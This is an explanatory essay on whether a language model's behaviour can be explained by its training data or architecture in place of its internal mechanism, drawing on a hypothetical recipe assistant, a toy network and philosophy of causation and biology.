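# Whether training data or architecture can explain a model's behaviour in place of its internal mechanism

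## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks are computer programs that get their abilities from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers design the training process but not the abilities it produces. So when a trained network does something odd, nobody can look up the responsible line of code. Some people look for an explanation in how the network was made, including the text it learned from, the answers that earned a reward, and the layout of its parts. Others try to trace what happens inside the network between a particular input and a particular output.

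This report asks whether explaining a model's behaviour by its training data or architecture can stand in for explaining it by its internal mechanism. The question doesn't quite have a yes or no answer, because "explain" and "stand in for" can each mean several different things.

### From training to output

Two lines of notation hold the whole causal chain.

θ = Train(data, architecture, objective, optimiser, seed)

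y = f(x; θ)

Training takes the ingredients in the brackets, together called the *training set-up*, and returns θ (theta), a long list of numbers called weights. Each time someone uses the model, the network computes an output y from an input x, such as a typed request, with the weights held fixed.

A network consists of many small units called neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The architecture determines how many neurons there are and how they are connected. Many possible networks share the same architecture, and a full set of weights specifies one of them. An *activation* is the number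 a neuron outputs for a particular input, so it is computed anew for each input while the weights stay fixed.

The architecture is used in training and also gives f its form, so it still directly affects how the model responds to a request. The training data affect the response only through the weights.

Most of the models in this debate are transformer language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a block of ordinary neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and an internal representation of the text that passes from layer to layer. An attention block contains several *attention heads*. Each head lets the computation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions, so a word in one sentence can affect how the model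 processes a word in the next. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. A separate step picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Strictly, y is the set of probabilities, and the word on the screen also depends on a random draw.

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. The objective, usually called a loss function, is a rule for scoring the network's errors. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights to lower the loss, and the seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights.

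Consider a toy network with one weight, w, that computes f(x; w) = w·x. Let the only training example be x = 2 with the correct answer 6, let the loss be the squared error (6 − 2w)², and let the random seed set w = 1 at the start. The network outputs 2, which is too low by 4. The slope of the loss is −16, so an optimiser that moves the weight downhill by a tenth of the slope raises w to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. Another step gives w = 2.92 and an output of 5.84, and with further steps the weight approaches 3. One can then discard the example, because the network holds only a number very close to 3 and no record of where it came from. It is obvious how this network works, since it only multiplies by 3, but it is not at all obvious how a network with billions of weights works.

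Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word in sentences from a vast collection of text. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, describes connections that start out random and change through trillions of tiny tweaks. *Post-training* then refines the model for particular tasks or a particular manner, for instance by rewarding some answers over others. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, reports that gains in ability increasingly come from this later stage. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so the training line of the notation applies to each stage in turn.

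*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) takes the common view that the training procedure is transparent, that students write their own versions of it in a first course, and that only the finished network is opaque. Stein and Raidl disagree about training, because even designers with full access to the process struggle to explain what happens during it, such as "grokking", in which a network begins to handle new cases long after it has fitted its training examples. Both can be right, because knowing the update rule is different from knowing why it led to these weights and not others. The philosophical literature distinguishes ignorance about training from ignorance about the trained network. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) quotes Søgaard's definitions, on which *training opacity* is the inability of experts to say how the data led to the parameters,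 and *inference opacity* is their inability to say why an input leads to an output. Each kind of opacity corresponds to one line of the notation, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

### "Why did it do that?"

Suppose a supermarket runs a recipe assistant. A customer in Leeds asks it how to make fluffy pancakes, and it answers with a recipe in cups. She owns a kitchen scale but no measuring cups. Why did the assistant give the quantities in cups?

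She may want to know why it wrote cups *rather than grams*. Philosophers call this a contrastive question, and they call the alternative that did not happen the *foil*. Speakers mostly leave the foil unsaid, which causes misunderstandings. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, retell how the bank robber Willie Sutton explained that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. His questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, but Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

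In their experiment, 200 people in four groups read the same fifteen vignettes. One group judged which foil somebody had in mind when asking why an event happened. Their choices correlated most strongly with what another group thought could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with what people expected beforehand (0.58) or thought most similar to the actual event (0.62). If that carries over to questions about software, people with different expectations will interpret the same five words differently. The customer expected grams, but an engineer who knows that the assistant gave grams until Tuesday has another comparison in mind.

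The comparison determines what can count as an answer. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose the customer asked the same assistant for shortbread yesterday and got a recipe in grams. Her question is now "why cups today but grams yesterday?" Both answers came from the same weights, so they share the same training set-up, and citing it fails the condition. Something about today's request meets the condition, perhaps the word "fluffy", which is associated with American pancakes.

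If a rival supermarket's assistant gets the same request and answers in grams, the difference must lie in how the two companies built and trained their models, or in the resulting weights. The engineer's question about Tuesday similarly compares the model before an update with the model after it. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of comparison: between two possible properties of one thing, between two things, and between one thing at two times. When "Why cups rather than grams?" is asked about a single request, with no real case to compare it with, an answer might cite the wording, the training text or something inside the network.

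The customer may instead be asking why the assistant has this *disposition*, that is, why it tends to give cups when people ask for pancakes. An answer could be that most of the pancake recipes in its pretraining text came from American websites. OpenAI faced a similar question about its own models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit in part to unusually high rewards during training for a "Nerdy" personality. This explains the tendency, but not why a goblin turned up in one reply and not in the next.

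Or she may want to know *how* the assistant gets from her request to the word "cups". Here the answer is a sequence of steps. Perhaps an attention head carries information from "pancakes" to the position where a unit is due, and neurons in later layers then raise the probability of "cups". (This is invented, like the rest of the example. Finding out whether it is true would take experiments on the network.)

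In the Quanta interview, Saphra distinguishes sharply between how a model works and why it works that way. Researchers might find a neuron that is active when a model is about to produce French, and might even get more French by increasing the neuron's activation. They would then know something about how the model works, but not why it works that way.

The vocabulary is not settled. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adapts the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to machine learning and also separates "why" from "how", but his why-questions ask which regularity in the world the behaviour tracks. For the recipe assistant, that would be the link between American dishes and cup measures, in the training text or in the requests it now receives. He writes that one answers a why-question by "looking out" at the environment and a how-question by "looking inside". Saphra's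 "why" is instead about the course of training, and a particular run may fail to pick up a regularity that is present in the data. Some questions also have no foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work on how people explain things to each other, reports the view that a plain "why P?" calls for an unbroken causal chain. For the pancakes, that chain includes both lines of notation, from the American websites through the weights to the word.

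### Three senses of standing in

Three kinds of explanation are relevant here. A *training-data explanation* is based on the examples a model was trained on, the distribution of that data or the outputs that training rewarded. An *architecture-level explanation* is based on the network's design, such as its depth, its attention or the way it splits text into tokens, regardless of the values of its weights. A *mechanistic explanation* describes how internal parts, through their activities and organisation, turn an input into an output. Whether either of the first two can replace a mechanistic explanation is at least three separate questions.

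**Does it answer the same question?** An account of the American websites explains why the assistant tends towards cups, but even a true and detailed account doesn't explain how it arrives at the word. If the customer wants to know how, the account fails this test, though it may be an excellent answer to a different question.

The claim that training and design determine a model's internal mechanism means that, given the facts about them, only one mechanism is possible. Whether this is true depends largely on which facts are included. The complete training set-up, down to the seed, narrows the possibilities far more than a single fact such as "it read a lot of American recipes", which many different sets of weights could fit. Even if the set-up determines the mechanism, someone who knew every ingredient of a training run might have no way to learn what it produces except to carry it out and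 examine the result. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues similarly that one cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops during training.

**Does it serve the same uses?** The uses are prediction, repair and detection. People who know that the model was trained on American websites can predict that it will use cups for brownies and cobbler too. They can try to repair this by adding metric recipes and retraining. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports a similar repair at OpenAI, which shut off the Nerdy personality and removed the faulty reward. Zednik, however, ties repair to the internal mechanism. Engineers who know the states between input and output can change them directly, and he expects such changes to be more wide-ranging and systematic than changes to the input.

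Detection means finding out that a model has a disposition before it does harm. In Zednik's example, examiners must discover whether a loan system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. A biased set of past loans would give them reason to suspect that it has, but wouldn't prove it. They might settle the question by testing the system's outputs or by looking inside it.

A "yes" in one sense doesn't imply a "yes" in the others. The supermarket might be able to use the websites to predict and fix the cups without anyone knowing how the network produces them. A complete training set-up might determine every weight in the mechanism and still be useless to an examiner who has a week to decide about the loan system.

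Researchers disagree on this question. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, hold that, at least for now, people understand networks best through the compact rules that produce them: the learning rule, architecture and loss function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, hold that looking at a language model's learning objective, architecture or parameters will not reveal how it produces its behaviour.

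## Distal and proximate causes of a model's behaviour

Biologists have had a similar disagreement. Some study how an animal's body produces its behaviour, and others study how the species came to behave that way. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961) that many heated disputes about "the cause" of something arose because the two sides had different causes in mind.

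### Warblers and thermostats

Mayr asks why a warbler in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. He lists four causes and considers them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain environmental signals, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays all year. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate. A cold air mass with northerly winds also passed over that day. For Mayr, the *proximate* causes are the bird's physiological state, the short days and the cold. The *ultimate* causes are the lack of winter food and the genetic constitution, which natural selection built into the system over thousands of generations. He thinks a complete understanding requires both kinds of cause.

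For a language model, "distal" is a safer word than "ultimate", because training data have causes of their own, such as the people who wrote the recipes. A *distal cause* lies far back in the causal chain, as training data do, while a *proximate cause* operates as the model produces the output. When the supermarket's assistant answers in cups, the customer's request corresponds to the cold air, and the American websites correspond to the warbler's evolutionary past. The weights are harder to classify. Mayr counts the genetic constitution as an ultimate cause, although the bird carries its genes as it flies. Weights are also the product of a history, but they take part in every computation, so they are proximate causes that have distal causes of their own.

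Mayr adds that the behaviour history builds in can be more or less specific. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest, yet seeks out other cowbirds once it is independent, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched gosling follows the first moving object it can. An assistant that gives measurements in cups regardless of what the customer writes is like the cowbird. One that copies the units from a recipe the customer has pasted in is more like the gosling, because training explains why it copies but the units come from the recipe.

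Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the subject into four questions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists them as what a behaviour is for, what stages it evolved through, what mechanism in the animal causes it, and how it develops during the animal's life. The paper also gives a version for machines, adapted from a 2019 article by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues. In this version, "mechanism" still means the internal mechanism. "Development" covers the engineering methods by which a machine acquires its behaviour, including training datasets and architecture. "Evolution" covers the incentives that shaped the dominant models, and "function" covers a machine's purpose or its consequences. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* adds that such consequences make particular machines more or less common. If recipes in cups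 sold a lot of measuring cups, and other supermarkets copied the assistant for that reason, this would be part of its function and evolution. The American websites would still belong to its development.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's training objective to the evolutionary pressures on an organism. It suggests that studying the objective could help explain the model, as studying aerodynamics helps biologists explain bird flight. Training resembles evolution in that it gradually favours whatever scores well, but it also resembles development, because it happens to a single individual that has no offspring. On either comparison, training data are distal causes of the model's behaviour.

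Architecture is harder to classify. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) uses Aristotle's four causes and treats the architecture as a network's material cause and the optimisation process as its efficient cause, whereas the adapted Tinbergen scheme puts both under development. Each choice makes sense because the architecture is both a distal and a proximate cause.

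The distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which the philosopher Fred Dretske drew in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, suits machines better. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with his home thermostat, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is what someone did earlier to wire the thermostat to the heater rather than the washing machine. In the same way, a request for fluffy pancakes triggers a recipe, and training on American websites structured the assistant to give the measurements in cups.

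Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives a computer example in which moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and hardware and programming conditions are the structuring causes. Those conditions seem to be present while the cursor moves, whereas the wiring of Ludwig's thermostat took place earlier. The structuring causes of the assistant's answer are its architecture and weights if we follow the computer example, but the events of its training if we follow the thermostat example. Ludwig observes that a cause is structuring only relative to a particular effect. The wiring, for example, triggered the thermostat's connection to the heater. Likewise, an American recipe triggers a small change in the weights during training and helps to structure many later answers.

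*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism of Dretske, that he explained why a *type* of internal state causes a type of movement, but not why a particular state causes a particular movement. Much the same is true of training data, which can explain why a language model tends to behave in a certain way but not why it did so in a single case, as OpenAI's goblins showed.

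Ludwig also raises an objection from what he calls the plasticity of behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, return the insult, or plot your public embarrassment, depending on what else I believe and want. If an internal state got its role by causing one sort of movement, that history doesn't explain why the state now helps to cause a different sort. Language models might raise the same difficulty. Suppose that training on recipes produced an attention head that carries information about a dish's nationality to the position where a unit of measurement comes next, and that a customer then asks for a limerick about pancakes. The head may affect the limerick too. The recipes would explain why the head is there, but they wouldn't explain the limerick well. The more a model combines what it has learned in new ways, the less a list of its training examples will explain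 a particular answer.

### When behaviour feeds back into training

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, object that causation in biology often runs in both directions. Mayr's warbler makes the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes look easy because its migration has no effect on the winter. Peahens' preferences, however, favour certain tails in peacocks, and the tails in turn affect which preferences are advantageous. A peahen's choice of mate is therefore a proximate mechanism that also belongs in the ultimate explanation of the tail. Similarly, earthworms change the structure and chemistry of their soil, and this affects which of their descendants do well. Development also influences which variants selection can act on, because the way a lineage's bodies grow makes some variants likelier than others.

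Laland and colleagues agree with Mayr that answers to how-questions and why-questions complement each other. They reject his further idea that an ultimate explanation can leave out proximate processes.

Similarly, the effect of a training example depends on the state of the network at the time. Even in the toy network with one weight and one example, the example raised the weight by 1.6 when the weight was 1, but by only 0.32 when it was 2.6. So no single account of what a training recipe did to the model holds for the whole of training.

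A model's behaviour can also affect later training. In pretraining on a fixed collection of text, the weights have no influence on which text comes next, but in training by reward, the model writes some answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, the optimiser changes the weights, and the changed weights produce the next batch of answers. If the assistant never answers in grams, no answer in grams can earn a reward, however large that reward would be. Behaviour can also affect training more slowly through the internet, where people may post the assistant's recipes and a later model may learn from them.

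This affects whether training data can replace the mechanism in an explanation. Explaining how a model acquired a disposition may require describing the mechanism it already had halfway through training, in which case the account of training includes some mechanistic explanation. How often this happens in real training runs is an empirical question. Laland and colleagues treat Mayr's one-way causation as the special case in which feedback is negligible, and pretraining may come fairly close to that case.

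### Training data as a cause

The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation, which he set out at length in 2003, offers a usable test of whether training data are a cause of what a model does or only part of the background. X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position isn't a cause of storms, however well it predicts them.

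Mayr quotes an example that fits the test well. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb replied that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland could make their legs grow at any time, even when they were too young to live on land. This intervention shows that something in the gland is a cause of leg growth, but it doesn't show that the earlier writers were wrong about why frogs have legs.

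Engineers can apply the same test to training data. The supermarket could replace every American recipe in the training text with the same recipe in grams, then retrain with the same architecture, objective, optimiser and seed. If the new assistant answers in grams, the American measures were a cause of the original assistant's use of cups. Deleting the websites would be a worse experiment, because it would also remove a lot of information about pancakes and shorten the training. In the toy network, if the example pairs the input 2 with 8 instead of 6, the weight approaches 4 instead of 3, and an input of 5 gives about 20 instead of about 15. Retraining a large model is expensive but possible, which is all the account requires. So training data can cause behaviour, rather than merely correlate with it.

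The data cause the weights and the weights cause the output, but concluding from this, without the experiment, that the data cause the output assumes that a cause of a cause is always a cause. Hall, in *2 concepts of causation*, calls this thesis transitivity and contrasts it with dependence, the idea at the centre of counterfactual analyses of causation. A causal chain can connect two things even when the second hardly depends on the first. In the toy network, the seed set the starting weight to 1. Had it been 2, every weight along the way would have been different, but the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, and after ten steps it is about one ten-millionth. The output therefore hardly depends on the seed, although an unbroken chain connects them. Real networks can be far more sensitive to the seed. Still, the output may hardly depend on a single recipe page among millions,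 in that the model learned from the page but would have said "cups" without it.

A great many things pass Woodward's test. To compare them, Woodward used two further notions in a 2010 paper on causation in biology. A causal relation is *stable* to the extent that it continues to hold when the background changes. If American recipes lead to cups with any seed and in both small and large networks, the relation is stable in those respects. It is unstable in another respect if a short round of post-training on British cookery removes the habit. The relation between one attention head and the word "cups" might hold for every pancake recipe this assistant will ever write, but fail in the rival's assistant, where the corresponding head does something else. Neither the distal cause nor the proximate one has to be more stable overall.

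*Proportionality*, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992), means citing a cause at the right level of detail. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It pecks because the triangle is red. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" is too general. By this standard, "it learned from the internet" is too general to explain the cups. A complete list of the recipe pages would be too specific if any large American collection would have had the same effect.

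Explanations from inside a network can fail in the same way, even when they stay very close to the output and leave nothing out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a "straightforward explanation" of an output as a trace of the network's whole computation on that input. Such a trace exists for every network and amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y, but it typically isn't a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Similarly, Millière and Buckner think that writing a language model out as one giant mathematical function would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

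The interventionist account doesn't privilege internal causes either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) consider support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, since knowing which parts are responsible for a behaviour shows how one might change it. A good training-data explanation also supports intervention, though the change is made earlier, to the training data. Williams and colleagues also note that some critics of mechanistic explanation in neuroscience and psychology favour explanations that are causal in the interventionist sense but don't describe a mechanism. An explanation that cites American websites would be of this kind.

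### The screening-off argument

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that training data explain an output. Once the weights exist, the thought goes, they do all the work. A nearer cause *screens off* a farther one when, with the nearer cause fixed, the farther one makes no difference to the effect. The argument then runs:

1. With the weights and the input fixed, the training data make no difference to the output.
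2. What makes no difference once nearer causes are fixed does not explain.
3. So the training data do not explain the output.

Premise 1 is true because the training data don't appear in y = f(x; θ). With the toy network's weight held at 3, an input of 5 gives 15 whether the weight came from the example (2, 6), from (1, 3), or from someone typing in a 3. If an assistant looks up recipes while it answers, those recipes are part of the input, even if it also learned from them earlier. The premise doesn't extend to architecture. With the same weight of 3, a network that adds its weight to the input instead of multiplying by it turns 5 into 8. So even if the argument works, it rules out only training data.

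Premise 2 is much less plausible. Some of its appeal may come from people's habit of keeping explanations short by mentioning only the causes closest to the outcome. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite psychological work on this habit. They add that people who study networks don't have to do this, because they can intervene throughout the network and can simplify with a higher-level causal model that is still faithful to the detailed one.

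Biologists don't accept premise 2 in their own field. Laland and colleagues draw Mayr's picture as a causal graph, in which a trait is independent of everything earlier once the present genes and environment are given. Nobody concludes from this that natural selection fails to explain the trait. They also describe the general case of a chain from X to Y to Z. With Y fixed, X and Z are independent, but X is still an *indirect* cause of Z, because changing X changes Y, which changes Z. Under premise 2, this independence is a reason to ignore X, even though any cause that works only through Y has it.

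Applying premise 2 inside the network creates a worse problem. In an extended version of the toy example, a first unit multiplies the input by 3 and a second unit adds 1 to the result, so an input of 5 becomes 15 and then 16. If we hold the middle value at 15, changing the first unit's weight or the input makes no difference to the output. By premise 2, then, neither the first unit nor the input explains why the network gave 16.

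The same is true of language models. If we fix every activation in a late layer, at every position in the text, the earlier layers make no further difference to the probabilities for the next word. By Premise 2, then, neither the attention head that carried information from "pancakes" nor the customer's request explains the cups. Only the last bit of arithmetic does. The premise therefore proves too much, because it would remove almost every circuit from the explanation along with the training data, and the people who find the argument attractive usually want to keep the circuits.

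The best reply is that circuits still help explain a model's behaviour even though a late layer screens them off. That layer's activations are fixed only within a single request. They vary across requests, and a circuit shows how a difference in the input becomes a difference in the output. The training data are the same for every request to the same model, so they can't explain why two of its answers differ.

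This reply is correct, but it implicitly replaces premise 2 with something like Lipton's Difference Condition, under which a factor explains a difference only if it varies between the cases compared. That condition allows training data to explain a difference between two models that learned from different data.

If the new principle ruled out the training data because they don't vary between two requests, it would also rule out the weights, which are just as constant, and a circuit consists largely of weighted connections. The circuit still counts as an explanation because it is the route by which a change in the request changes the answer. The American websites helped create that route but aren't part of it.

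A weaker version of premise 2 is true. Someone who has the weights and the input can compute the output without knowing the training data, so the data add nothing to that one prediction. The training data can still be informative to someone who doesn't have the weights, or who has them but can't try every input that matters.

### Two networks with identical weights

In the screening-off argument, we hold a network's weights fixed and vary its past. A well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson does the same with a person's body. In 1987, he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks away and behaves just as Davidson would have.

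Now suppose that a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights as those of the supermarket's assistant. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. An engineer loads these weights into the same architecture. The two networks respond identically to every request (given the same random draws when picking words), although only the original was trained.

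Hall describes intrinsicness, the thesis that a process's causal structure depends only on its own non-causal character and the laws of nature. If that is right, the computation that leads from "pancakes" to "cups" has the same causal structure in both networks. Many, but not all, questions about the two networks therefore have the same answer.

| Question | Trained assistant | Accidental assistant |
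|---|---|---|
| Why cups today but grams yesterday? | The two requests differed, and the network handles them differently | The same |
| How does it get from "pancakes" to "cups"? | Through a particular circuit | The same |
| What would it answer without a certain attention head? | Whatever the remaining parts produce | The same |
| What would further training on metric recipes do? | It would change the present weights in a particular way | The same |
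| How come it tends to give cups? | Its training text included many American recipes | Coincidence |
| What if the American websites had used grams? | It might have answered in grams | It would still have answered in cups |

The row about further training is perhaps the surprising one. The next training step depends on the present weights and the new examples, so a repair that works on one assistant works on the other. (Some optimisers also keep a running record of recent changes, which the engineer would have to clear for both.) She therefore doesn't strictly need to know the old training data to repair a model, although it might help her choose the new examples.

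People disagree about what a thing's past contributes to what goes on inside it now. On Dretske's theory, as Ludwig presents it, an internal state represents something only if it came to control behaviour *because* it indicated that thing. No activation in the accidental assistant came to control behaviour because of what it indicated, so on this theory none of them represents American cooking, even though they are numerically identical to the trained assistant's. Ludwig finds this sort of result hard to believe in the human case. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps you yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, he argues, you would still be comfortable explaining that person's actions by their reasons. He concludes that ordinary explanations of actions aren't about learning histories, although his main case against Dretske rests on other objections.

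Engineers can mostly avoid this dispute. If a representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses as such, then whether a pattern qualifies depends on what it correlates with and what it does now. Both are the same in the two assistants, so an intervention on the pattern would have the same effect in each.

The trained assistant's past can even help predict what the accidental one will do. Once the engineer knows that the weights match, she can infer from the American websites that the accidental assistant will probably use cups for brownies, and she'll be right as often as she is about the trained one. The websites had no effect on the accidental assistant, but they are good evidence about it because it has the same weights as the assistant trained on them. So the fact that training data predict a behaviour doesn't show that they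 caused it.

A more ordinary version of this happens when someone downloads a model's weights without any record of its training. The model does have a training history, and somebody may know it, but the person who downloaded the weights can't look it up. She can still find out how the model gets from a request to an answer, and what happens when she changes a part or trains it further. To learn how it came to work that way, she has to reconstruct its training from whatever traces remain in its behaviour and weights.

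## What a mechanistic explanation requires

An engineer who has only a model's weights can still study the inside of the network, but many true statements about the inside don't explain the model's behaviour. For example, a supermarket's AI assistant multiplies many numbers whether it answers in cups or in grams, so pointing this out doesn't explain why it uses one unit rather than the other. Philosophers of science were asking what more an explanation needs long before language models existed, mostly with cells and brains in mind.

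### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three most cited. In a heart, the entities are chambers, valves and muscle, and the activities are contracting, opening and closing. The organisation matters as much as the parts, since the same valves fitted backwards wouldn't move blood around the body.

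*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the definition to neural networks (XAI is short for "explainable AI"). When a network classifies a photograph, the process starts with the input image. Successive layers pick out edges, lines and curves, then more complex shapes, and the process finishes when the network gives a probability for each label. For the recipe assistant, the starting condition is the customer's request and the finishing condition is a set of probabilities for the next token. Each part may contain a smaller mechanism. Rabiza follows Machamer and colleagues in holding that explanations stop at parts a field regards as unproblematic, so an explanation of why the assistant wrote "cups" doesn't need to include how a chip multiplies.

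The relevant parts may be ones the designers never named. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish the architecture that programmers specify before training from the structure that emerges during training, and they want to explain the emergent structure. Programmers choose the number of layers, how the neurons connect and the learning algorithm, but training determines which neurons respond to curves.

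### How it could work and how it does

In 1952, the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The equations were very successful, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they did not explain the pulse. Carl Craver, one of the three philosophers who proposed the 2000 definition, uses the case in *When mechanistic models explain* to show how a model can be useful without explaining. Some models only summarise data. Others sketch an explanation but cover the gaps with filler terms, or show how something could work, whether or not it does work that way.

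Filler terms are easy to use when explaining a language model's behaviour. "The assistant recognises an American dish and selects the appropriate units" sounds like a mechanism, but "recognises" and "selects" stand in for steps that the sentence doesn't describe.

*Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) separates two scales in Craver's work. One goes from how-possibly to how-plausibly to how-actually, based on whether the mechanism described is the real one. The other goes from a sketch to a schema to a complete model, based on how much of the mechanism the account fills in. An account can do well on one scale and badly on the other. An engineer could describe every step of a circuit that the assistant doesn't use, or correctly identify one attention head and know nothing else about the mechanism.

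Correlations inside a system do little to explain its behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that blood flow increases while people perform a cognitive task but doesn't necessarily explain how they perform it. Millière and Buckner give a similar example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to decode some property of the text from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

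Kästner and Crook find a fuller explanation in work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found a curve-detecting circuit that spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. They synthesised images that excited particular neurons as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections back towards the input. They concluded that the circuit combines simple edge detectors into detectors for lines and early curves, and then combines those into curve detectors.

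The neurons might instead have detected a few particular curved objects, so the team showed them artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand, following the structure the team had described, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test. It is good evidence that the described algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour. But similar responses alone wouldn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, so the case also depends on what the team found when they traced the original weights.

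Millière and Buckner claim that looking at a language model's learning objective, architecture or parameters won't reveal how it produces its behaviour. They include the parameters, which are a proximate cause of that behaviour, so they are not just objecting to explanations that cite distal causes. They criticise what they call the Re-description Fallacy, the attempt to settle what a model can do by describing it as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. They think finding the mechanism requires intervening on the model's parts and seeing what changes.

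Olah's team, however, reported that the curve circuit implements "a simple algorithm that can be read off the weights". This is compatible with Millière and Buckner's claim, because the team could read the weights only after a lot of work on what each neuron responded to. But it suggests a modest reading of that claim, on which inspection alone isn't enough in practice, at least for a large model. The answer may still be in the weights, and someone may eventually find a quicker way to read it.

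### Definitions for neural networks

Olah coined the term *mechanistic interpretability*, which first appeared in public in 2020, and people have since used it in several senses. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical senses, along with two cultural ones that concern the research community rather than the method. The *narrow* technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms, in the network's intermediate representations, behind all or part of the change from input to output. It excludes experiments that only compare inputs with outputs and studies that only correlate activations with something else. The *broad* technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights. A probe of the recipe assistant's activations would be mechanistic only in the broad sense.

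Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A valid explanation in this field must meet four conditions:

- It is *model-level*. It explains why the network gives the probabilities it does, and not how the surrounding software picks a word, searches the web or combines several models.
- It is *ontic*, which means that it refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a causal sequence but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
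- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- It is *falsifiable*, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

The causal-mechanistic condition also excludes explanations by purpose and by general law. For example, one could explain why a heated metal rod lengthens by citing the law that all metals expand when heated. A causal-mechanistic explanation instead describes how heating makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and lengthens the rod.

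An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong about a particular network, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need a measure of fit. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* over a range of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer match the model's activations.

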